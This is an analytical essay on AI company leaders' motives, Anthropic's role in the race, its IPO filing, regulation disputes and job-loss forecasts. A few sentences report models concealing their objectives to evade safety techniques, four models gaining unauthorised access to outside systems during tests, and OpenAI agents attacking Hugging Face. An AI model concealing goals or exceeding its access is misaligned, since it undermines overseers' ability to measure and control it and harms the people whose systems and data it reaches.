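In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Samin argues that Anthropic's participation makes everyone die sooner and with higher probability. A commenter replies that he should separate whether Anthropic's capabilities work helps humanity survive from whether its people care about survival. The commenter strongly believes they do care, since misaligned AI would kill them too, but is unsure whether the capabilities work helps.

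The same commenter offered Samin some rough figures in Anthropic's favour. If the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, a company that put similar effort into both would speed up safety much more than capabilities. An extra $1 billion for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. The arithmetic is correct, but frontier developers don't divide their money equally, and their spending probably pushes rivals to spend more.

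It may be more useful to count the safety work that researchers finish before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose they do 100 units a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If a careful company joins the race, adds 20 units a year and brings the date forward by one year, the total becomes 120 units a year for nine years, or 1,080, so the company has helped. But if half of its safety staff would otherwise have done equally good work at a university, the company adds only 10 units a year, the total is 990, and it has done harm. Carlsmith thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it, but he warns that imagining the world without it means imagining what all of its staff would be doing instead.

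Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument has some merit. If early competition moved the schedule forward by a year, the time between models worth studying and models too dangerous to build stayed the same, though governments lost a year in which to prepare. Competition in 2026 is different because it shortens that time, and Amodei now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

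Founders may also misjudge how much they will add to a race. Big Technology reports that Anthropic meant to stay below 150 employees until its Claude chatbot took off in 2023. Eric Schmidt, an early investor, recalls that Amodei promised to lead a very small company, "which he did not". By 2026 Dubach was describing Anthropic as one of the most aggressive frontier developers in scaling up its models.

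### The benefits, and who may take the risk for them

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A critic can accept this and still object that a private company has no right to risk people's lives without their consent. Carlsmith, writing as a new employee, agrees that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

The usual reply is that delay also kills people who didn't consent to it. The strength of this reply depends on how much safer a delay would make AI and on who is waiting. Suppose waiting three years would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 5%, and AI that goes well would end fatal disease. Someone with a 0.3% chance of dying from disease each year would lose less than one percentage point of survival chance by waiting, and gain about five. Someone very old or ill, with a 10% chance each year, would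 have a 27% chance of dying before the cures arrived, so waiting would be worse for them. Most people alive are far closer to the first case. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably be better off if superintelligence came at least a few years later and was safer, and that the case for delay is stronger for anyone who cares about future generations.

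These arguments don't settle who is entitled to decide whether to take the risk. Even if the risk is worth taking, the people whose lives are at stake must consent to it, and a company's customers and shareholders can't consent for them. Amodei says that society must have a say, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Meanwhile, a developer's only defence is that rivals would impose the risk anyway, so its own participation doesn't increase the risk and may even reduce it. Its right to take part therefore depends on this race argument and on the calculations about speed, rather than on the technology's benefits.

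### Carlsmith's weighing

Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems seeking power. At Anthropic, he works on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. His post about the move is unusual because he accepts most of what critics say about Anthropic but still chose to join.

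He gives AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He doesn't think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thinks developers are relying either on luck or on getting AI systems to solve the problem for them, under intense commercial pressure and without being able to learn from the failures that matter most. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will do it otherwise. He adds that people can abuse this reason, for example as an excuse when they simply want to be "part of the action".

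He says that he has to judge the effect of his own work, so whether Anthropic does more good than harm doesn't settle his decision. He thinks it probably does more good, but is less sure than he would like to be. He takes seriously that a person who joins a harmful institution will normally strengthen whatever it does, but he still thinks some people do the right thing by working on safety inside companies that he considers worse than Anthropic.

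He acknowledges an obvious weakness in this particular job. Writing a rule that tells an AI not to take over the world is much easier than building an AI that obeys its rules, so most of the danger may lie with systems that ignore whatever he writes. He has some sympathy with this objection but thinks the work is worth trying. He also expects to learn a lot from seeing the subjects of his writing up close.

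He also worries about how the job might affect him and other people. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who care about AI safety, and he admits that he is adding to that share. His presence could lead outsiders to trust the company too much, which is partly why he published the post. He arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and says that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave.

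Carlsmith is vaguest about when Anthropic should quit. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. When readers asked what conditions he had in mind, one of them quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, Carlsmith's colleague at Anthropic, who was speaking for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In unclear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would respond with regulation or laughter. That is a reasonable question but a weak safeguard, because most cases are likely to be unclear, and a company under pressure will usually be able to conclude that stopping at that moment would achieve little.

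### Motives that are not arguments

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said that he could offer the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), which reports the exchange, compares Hinton's answer to a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

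Hinton's remark is fairly good evidence of his own motives, because it didn't flatter him and he could have given a more respectable answer. But he also told Bostrom that AI would not arrive before 2070, so the remark doesn't show that he was building something he expected to kill everyone soon. Curiosity also doesn't always draw people towards AGI. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher, says he would work on something else if he were trying his hardest to build AGI, and that he chose his area partly because it was "a really fun niche".

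Events in Amodei's life support his stated wish to cure disease. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of a rare illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years. Big Technology adds that after the death he moved his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology, years before he had an AI company to defend. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also told Big Technology that the loss had shaped his path. (Bloomberg Businessweek places the death in his teens, but the 2006 date fits the change of field better.) Amodei has since survived an early-stage cancer that he says doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These experiences explain why he wants powerful AI to exist better than they explain why he should run one of the companies building it. If his father's death were his only motive, he would be unlikely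 to ask the industry to slow down.

AI developers can make enormous amounts of money. According to an October 2026 report on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page, Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each. Amodei has committed to giving away "the vast majority" of his wealth, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, but if he kept a tenth of that share, he would still have about $2.9 billion.

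Employees who plan to donate their shares still have a conflict of interest. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee explains that the company matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares. Donating a $100 share can therefore bring a charity $400, so someone who planned to donate all the money would have an even stronger reason to want the price to rise. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now. He mentioned donations, but also security, freedom and perhaps raising children, and said that he gives weight to values that aren't altruistic.

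Another employee in the same discussion said that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, since he never noticed himself thinking about it when he argued for something that would cost Anthropic money. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and named some pressures he thought were much stronger, including his social environment, a secure job with high status, and having inside knowledge.

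He may be right about which pressures are strongest. When Gates asked Duvenaud what motivated him, Duvenaud said status was probably first, and that another huge motivator was being around people he admired, in his case people in AI safety. Loyalty seems to have mattered at Anthropic from the start. Several of its founders had worked together at OpenAI and shared a house, and they left as a group. Such loyalty can lead people to leave a company together, but it makes leaving alone harder.

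Duvenaud also told Gates, "I don't think our motivations are very clear to us." This applies to flattering and unflattering accounts alike, so a researcher who confesses to vanity isn't necessarily a more reliable witness than one who talks about curing cancer. People's actions when their motives conflict are better evidence. Staff who gave up their shares and kept arguing for the same policies would show that money wasn't driving them, but most people never face such a clear test. A bad motive doesn't make the race argument false, but it is a reason to check the argument more carefully, especially when the person who finds it convincing would be much poorer without it.

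### One stays and one leaves

Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic, while Jacob Coxon has left the industry, although both think extinction is a serious possibility and neither thinks Anthropic is clearly on course to prevent it. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger replied that he was correct. Their estimates aren't identical, however. Coxon gave no percentage in that post, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that Hubinger's "over 10%" covers a longer period.

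Hubinger and Coxon don't seem to disagree about the benefits of AI, since neither relied on them in his argument. They also seem to differ little, if at all, about Anthropic's character. Hubinger says the company is trying its best. Coxon says its staff understand the stakes well, but he objects to what they conclude. "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves," he wrote in a post that CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length.

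He doesn't accept that this justifies racing. He argues that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thinks there may be a better one, because the Hugging Face attack has made agreements between American developers more viable. He therefore doubts that rivals will build the technology anyway. He also thinks a private company has no right to make this gamble, even if they would.

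It is less clear that Hubinger accepts the race argument, which Coxon rejects. The Next Web takes Hubinger's reply to mean that he finds the argument a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but the words it quotes contain nothing about rivals. He may not need the argument, because he works on alignment. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he could defend his job only if Anthropic did more good than harm by taking part in the race. Hubinger could think that Anthropic should never have existed and still believe that, since it does, somebody should try to make its models safe. Carlsmith names him as an example of someone whose work seems right on those terms, and even Samin tells people who must work at Anthropic to work on alignment.

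Two people could therefore accept all the same premises and still decide differently about whether to stay, because their jobs differ. That can't fully explain Coxon's decision, since he could have asked for a safety job but left AI altogether. It would help to know whether he would have stayed if he had been sure no agreement was possible, and whether Hubinger would stay if the only job open to him were in pretraining.

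## Whether the warnings are sincere, self-serving or both

When Anthropic offered its shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, it told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some commentators admired the candour. Others saw the warning as advertising, because it implied that the company's product was powerful. A developer who warns about AI may also want rules that hurt competitors, or proof that it gave a warning if a disaster occurs.

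The table lists these four explanations and what one would expect to see if each were the main reason for a warning.

| Explanation | What the speaker wants | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Other people to know about a danger the speaker thinks is real | The same warning in private, before there is money in it, and when it costs the speaker something |
| Marketing | Customers, investors and recruits to infer power from danger | Louder warnings when the company is raising money, with more about the product's power than about its faults |
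| Regulatory capture | Rules that weigh more heavily on rivals | Proposals that spare the proposer, or that only rich companies can afford |
| Protection against blame | Proof of having warned | Broad warnings in legal documents, with little effort to change anything |

A chief executive may believe that AI could kill everyone, know that saying so impresses investors, favour a safety rule that would also burden a rival, and employ lawyers who want the danger disclosed in writing. An executive who benefits from a warning may still be right, so the warning should be judged on evidence about the risk rather than on the executive's word.

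### Warnings from before there was a product

Sam Altman published his first warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. That June, while he was co-founding it, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Neither remark could have helped sell a product, and a lawyer would have advised against the second. Garrison Lovely argues in The Obsolete Newsletter that what the founders of AI companies said a decade ago is probably close to what they thought.

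A reader replied that Altman's career also fits a less flattering story, in which he used the fear of extinction to win funding and support for OpenAI, then dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, and thinks OpenAI has gained more from hype than any other company. He still guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and Altman's view was unsurprising. But the reader has a point about funding. The early warnings are good evidence against product marketing but much weaker evidence against fundraising, because a new venture needs backers long before it needs customers. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014.

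There is also a little testimony about what founders say in private. Lovely once asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took existential risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", wrote that "usually it's quite a genuine concern". This is the account of one anonymous person whose salary comes from the industry. Still, founders who were only pretending would have had to keep pretending among colleagues, where it brought them no benefit.

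### The chief executives who don't warn

In late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech company to have said outright that AI poses an existential risk. If talk of extinction were good for technology companies in general, many more of these leaders should have been doing it. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction.

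The other executives mostly dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Andy Jassy, who now runs Amazon, promised shareholders astounding benefits without mentioning extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't address the question. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Lovely also records Nadella telling CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened.

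This comparison refutes the theory, popular among some critics on the left, that Big Tech invented the extinction story to distract people from AI's present harms. It does less to rule out self-interest at the specialised companies. Unlike Apple, a young company that asks investors for billions of dollars on the promise of AGI needs people to believe that superintelligence is coming.

Google offers a better comparison, because it owns DeepMind and both answer to the same shareholders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tracks how company leaders talk about extreme risks, and reports that DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly in interviews while Google's do not. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Google's Sundar Pichai said that the biggest risk "could be missing out", although he called the underlying danger "pretty high" a few months later. Shareholders'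 interests can't explain why DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sounds so much more worried than Pichai, his boss. People who found a company to build AGI have usually thought about its dangers for years, whereas the head of a search and advertising business may not have. Hassabis and Pichai also talk to different audiences, which could produce the same contrast even if they believe the same things.

### Altman's changing tone

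The Future of Life Institute's record describes Altman as appearing to have tempered his warnings, and Lovely's collection shows much the same change.

| Date | What Altman said | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Public question session |
| May 2023 | Nothing about extinction, but a request for federal licensing | Senate testimony under oath |
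| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Interview shortly before his dismissal |
| September 2024 | The only risk he names is disruption to jobs | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI | Congressional testimony |
| 2025 | Living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" | Essay, *The Gentle Singularity* |

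Lovely connects the change to OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's growing power, but allows that Altman may simply have changed his mind as he saw how AI developed. A change of mind can't explain everything, because in May 2023 Altman both left extinction out of an answer to senators and signed the statement that called its prevention a global priority. His beliefs are unlikely to have shifted that much within a month, so the audience must have affected what he chose to mention.

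His position on regulation also changed, in a way that doesn't fit the capture theory, because someone who wanted licences to keep out competitors would have kept asking for them. The request may have been easy to make in 2023 because it concerned systems that did not yet exist. In November 2023, he said current models were "fine" and that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary "even for the next couple of generations", which OpenAI was selling by 2025.

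Chief executives don't always soften their warnings as their companies grow, however. Dario Amodei told an interviewer in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", but in September 2026, with Anthropic many times larger, he called for the whole industry to slow down. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Altman agreed within hours. Both men had by then seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and people who believe in a danger should sound more worried after such an event. But the public was also more worried by then, which made agreeing easier.

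### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has called Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument intensified in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Jensen Huang has similarly complained that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Sacks added that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the American driver-licensing office known for its queues. He said models would wait in line for approval, and China would not impose the same constraints on itself.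 He summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), gives the most detailed version of the charge. Its author, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, compares Amodei's proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheap generic ones. He objects to three of them:

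- Mandatory testing before release, which Miller says only rich companies could afford and which would push out open-source models, the kind anyone can download and run.
- Complex compliance rules, which Anthropic has the staff to follow and a ten-person start-up does not.
- Controls on exporting advanced chips, which he says have led China to spend billions building a chip industry of its own.

Miller's second objection rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would pay half of its revenue.

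Amodei replied in a long post on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. An exemption for companies with less than, say, $500 million in revenue would eliminate the start-up's bill, but a company with $600 million would still pay over 3% of its revenue, a hundred times Anthropic's share. His reply therefore works for the ten-person firm in Miller's example but not for a mid-sized company that might soon become a serious rival.

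Amodei has less of an answer on open-source models. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can withdraw it if a regulator objects, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Any power to reverse a release would therefore burden open developers more, and their free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for open developers while dealing with the specific risks of their models. The safety concern is real, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in such rules, so his support for them doesn't show which one motivates him.

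Kahn disagrees with Sacks, arguing that many regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains find those rules easier to follow. The example shows that regulation needn't produce a monopoly, but it applies less well to AI, where the cost of computing power already limits frontier development to a few companies.

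### Proposals that burden the proposer

Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it a lot. It has offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and laptops, whatever its competitors do. It also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and the company with the best model and the most customers would lose the most money from a blocked release.

The effect of a limit on the pace of progress depends on whom it covers. If it applied only to the most advanced companies, those behind could catch up, and the leaders would be giving up some of their advantage. If it slowed everyone equally, the ranking would stay the same. Trent suspects something like the latter and calls the plan "a cartel with a chaplain". He notes that it would also deny chips to China, which would keep Chinese developers from catching up while the leading companies slowed down.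 How the eventual rules treat the company in fourth or fifth place would help show whether pacing is self-serving.

Anthropic has also faced government penalties for its positions. As Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic may not have foreseen such a heavy penalty when it refused, so its later conduct is better evidence of its sincerity. Its share filing warned of "political backlash" over its safety stance, as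 Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, and Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as saying the company had no plans to change its behaviour.

The warnings may also have backfired. In June, the government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Yann LeCun said the fear-mongering had finally worked.

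### Warnings before a share offering

Trent also charges that Anthropic uses "existential risk" as marketing. In his account, the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous capable models are, asks for rules that few others can afford to follow, and calls the result prudence. He accepts that swarms of hostile agents and AI-assisted biological weapons are serious problems, but he distrusts a remedy that always suits the firms already ahead.

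The timing gives him some support. In his essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later, and its share filing became public about six weeks after the essay.

But a sincere person would also have spoken in September. The Hugging Face attack was two months old, and Jacob Coxon, who forfeited equity by leaving, had just resigned with a public warning. Anthropic's immediate response to Coxon was to offer reassurance, which doesn't look like an attempt to market itself through fear. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. If it had wanted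 investors to hear about extinction, it could have drawn attention to Evan Hubinger's estimate instead.

Baker's criticism is also hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are marketing. He complains that Amodei has turned the public against AI, increased opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. If so, the warnings are poor advertising for the industry, although they could still help Anthropic against its competitors by making it look like the responsible choice. Amodei denies that he is the main cause of public hostility. He thinks that the public distrusts AI companies because they "haven't yet delivered" on their promises to benefit the world, and that no marketing campaign will fix this.

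### What Anthropic told its investors

Executives seldom face consequences for a careless remark in an interview. But investors can sue if the registration statement that a company files before first selling shares in the United States misstates something important or leaves out something they needed to know. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, pointed out that if the company understated the danger, its own head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. The website expected the lawyers to describe the risk of extinction in language suited to securities law.

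Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes passages that describe a catastrophe and then say it could adversely affect the business. But the filing also refers to "existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledges the concern exists even "within our organization".

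The filing also contains admissions that would not appeal to potential customers, such as a bank deciding whether to let Claude work on its accounts. Anthropic says that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them obtained an individual's personal information.

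Legal penalties mainly discourage leaving risks out, though, because shareholders who lose money complain about dangers a company didn't disclose and hardly ever about disclosed dangers that never appeared. A cautious lawyer would therefore include the sentence on existential risk whether or not anyone at Anthropic believed it, so protection against blame explains this warning better than it explains any other. Extinction itself would not lead to lawsuits, but a cyberattack that cost billions would lead to many. The account of the four break-ins is more reliable because it describes specific events and the company could be sued if it were false, but it is evidence about the models rather than about Amodei's beliefs.

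Many pages of the risk factors in Anthropic's filing concern ordinary business matters, such as keeping staff, securing computing power and depending on a few large customers. Reporters emphasized the length of the section, which Mills puts at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The next longest in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and does not warn of human extinction.

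Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He suspects that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. They are comparing the filing with different things. The warning is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings, but mild compared with what Hubinger says. He puts the chance that the technology kills everyone at over one in ten, whereas saying it "could pose" a risk is consistent with a chance of one in a million.

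The filing also shows how Anthropic presents safety to investors. In the draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic said that returns on safety investment were unclear but that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

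DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. Investors may have bought the shares even if they believed the warning. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction gains nothing by staying out, because extinction would make their savings worthless wherever they put them. To that investor, the shares are worth whatever they would fetch in the other 90% of cases.

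### Reassurance pays too

Companies also have reasons to say that AI is safe. A product is easier to sell if customers think it is safe, legislators who aren't worried about AI pass fewer rules, and an executive who never mentioned a danger is harder to accuse of having known about it.

Huang has a larger financial stake in this debate than almost anyone. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and slower AI development or tighter export controls would reduce its sales. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he told the *New Yorker*. In the same period he told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a precaution that is hard to reconcile with that dismissal.

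Zuckerberg's case includes some evidence of motive. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes Zuckerberg inviting Musk to dinner in 2014 and bringing LeCun and other researchers to persuade Musk that his fears were misguided. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He may well have believed what his researchers said. In 2024 he said he lay awake worrying that an untrustworthy government or company would have the only very strong AI. That fear favours giving models away, as Meta was then doing.

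LeCun's view is harder to attribute to an employer's interest, since he called existential fears "complete B.S." while at Meta and has not changed his mind since leaving, though he now has AMI Labs to promote. Sacks and Baker are investors, and technology investors have reasons to dislike rules that slow technology down. Nearly everyone in this argument has a financial stake, so a stake alone should not disqualify a speaker.

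Silence is even harder to interpret. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. In November 2025, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. One employee's speech is weak evidence of what Liang thinks, but it does suggest that his silence shouldn't be taken as agreement with the sceptics.

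### Separating belief from convenience

A warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when insincere people are less likely to give it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer believes in the danger. If 95% of believers would mention existential risk in a prospectus, and 80% of non-believers with careful lawyers would too, then finding it there raises that chance only to 54%. If 20% of believers would have published a blog post about the danger before they had a company, and only 4% of non-believers would have, then finding such a post raises the chance from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible figures would give the early post more weight than the prospectus.

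On this reasoning, the leading founders are unlikely to have made up their fears, but it is much harder to say whether they would hold the same opinions without the money. People worried about AI founded Anthropic, so its beliefs, brand and policies all have the same source, and each makes the others more convincing to its staff. Self-interest may also have affected some opinions more than others. It is uncomfortable for a developer to believe that AI could kill everyone, but more comfortable for a careful company to believe that this danger is a reason for a careful company to be in the lead. Most of the evidence of sincerity concerns the belief in the danger.

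Evidence about the second half would have to come from a case in which the safer policy put a competitor ahead. For instance, Amodei might have to choose whether to support a rule that protected the public but let OpenAI overtake Anthropic. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closest so far, since the company's refusal gave the government a reason to buy from competitors, but it was about surveillance and weapons rather than extinction.

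## How developers talk about jobs, misuse and concentrated power

Most of what developers say about risk concerns harms that humanity would survive, such as those from surveillance and weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Even Dario Amodei lists AI turning against people as only one of five categories of risk.

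In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared around 2027. The geniuses might be hostile, terrorists might hire them, or a dictator might use them to seize power. They might trade peacefully and still put everyone else out of work. Or they might change the world so quickly that something unforeseen goes wrong, such as people becoming addicted to talking to them.

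### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast, made in a May 2025 interview, is that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which carried the interview, adds that other leading AI executives had voiced the same worry in private.

Amodei's forecast is imprecise. He says "could", which doesn't commit him to a particular probability, and his window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He also leaves unclear what happens to the people in those jobs. When he restated the forecast in January 2026, he wrote that AI could "displace" the jobs. A paralegal who loses a job and finds another within a month counts as displaced, but adds almost nothing to the unemployment rate.

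Economists have a standard reply, which Amodei sets out himself. When machines did 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the other 10%, and so produce ten times as much. Whether this protects jobs depends on demand. If AI does 90% of the work of drafting contracts and clients then want ten times as many, law firms need as many junior lawyers as before. If clients want five times as many, firms need half as many lawyers. If AI does 99% of the work, clients would have to want a hundred times as many contracts to keep the same number of lawyers employed.

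When machines took over nearly all farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei bets "pretty strongly" against a similar recovery this time. He thinks AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and it affects finance, consulting and law together, so a junior analyst can't simply switch to a similar profession. He also thinks it overtakes less able workers first, whatever their field. Developers also look for the tasks a model still does badly and train the next model on them. This matters most for the contract example, because the lawyers' jobs depend on the 10% that AI can't do.

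In May 2026 Amodei sounded more relaxed, saying that the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as changing the narrative, but his emphasis seems to have changed more than his opinion. He had already made the same point in January, as the first half of an argument. In June he returned to the second half, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

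Sam Altman is more hopeful. He wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Amodei could agree, since in one of his scenarios cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people don't have jobs. Altman's example leaves out what happened to lamplighters before the economy recovered. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Altman had confirmed some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for unrelated layoffs.

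The most detailed disagreement comes from inside Anthropic. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long the gaps will last. But McCrory allows for much larger disruption if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

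### What the employment figures can show

US unemployment was 4.2% in both June and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Roughly ten million more Americans would have to be out of work for it to reach 10%.

Hiring looks weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report's researchers suspect AI, but they also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Even if AI caused the whole gap and all 1.5 million people were unemployed, they would be less than 1% of the labour force.

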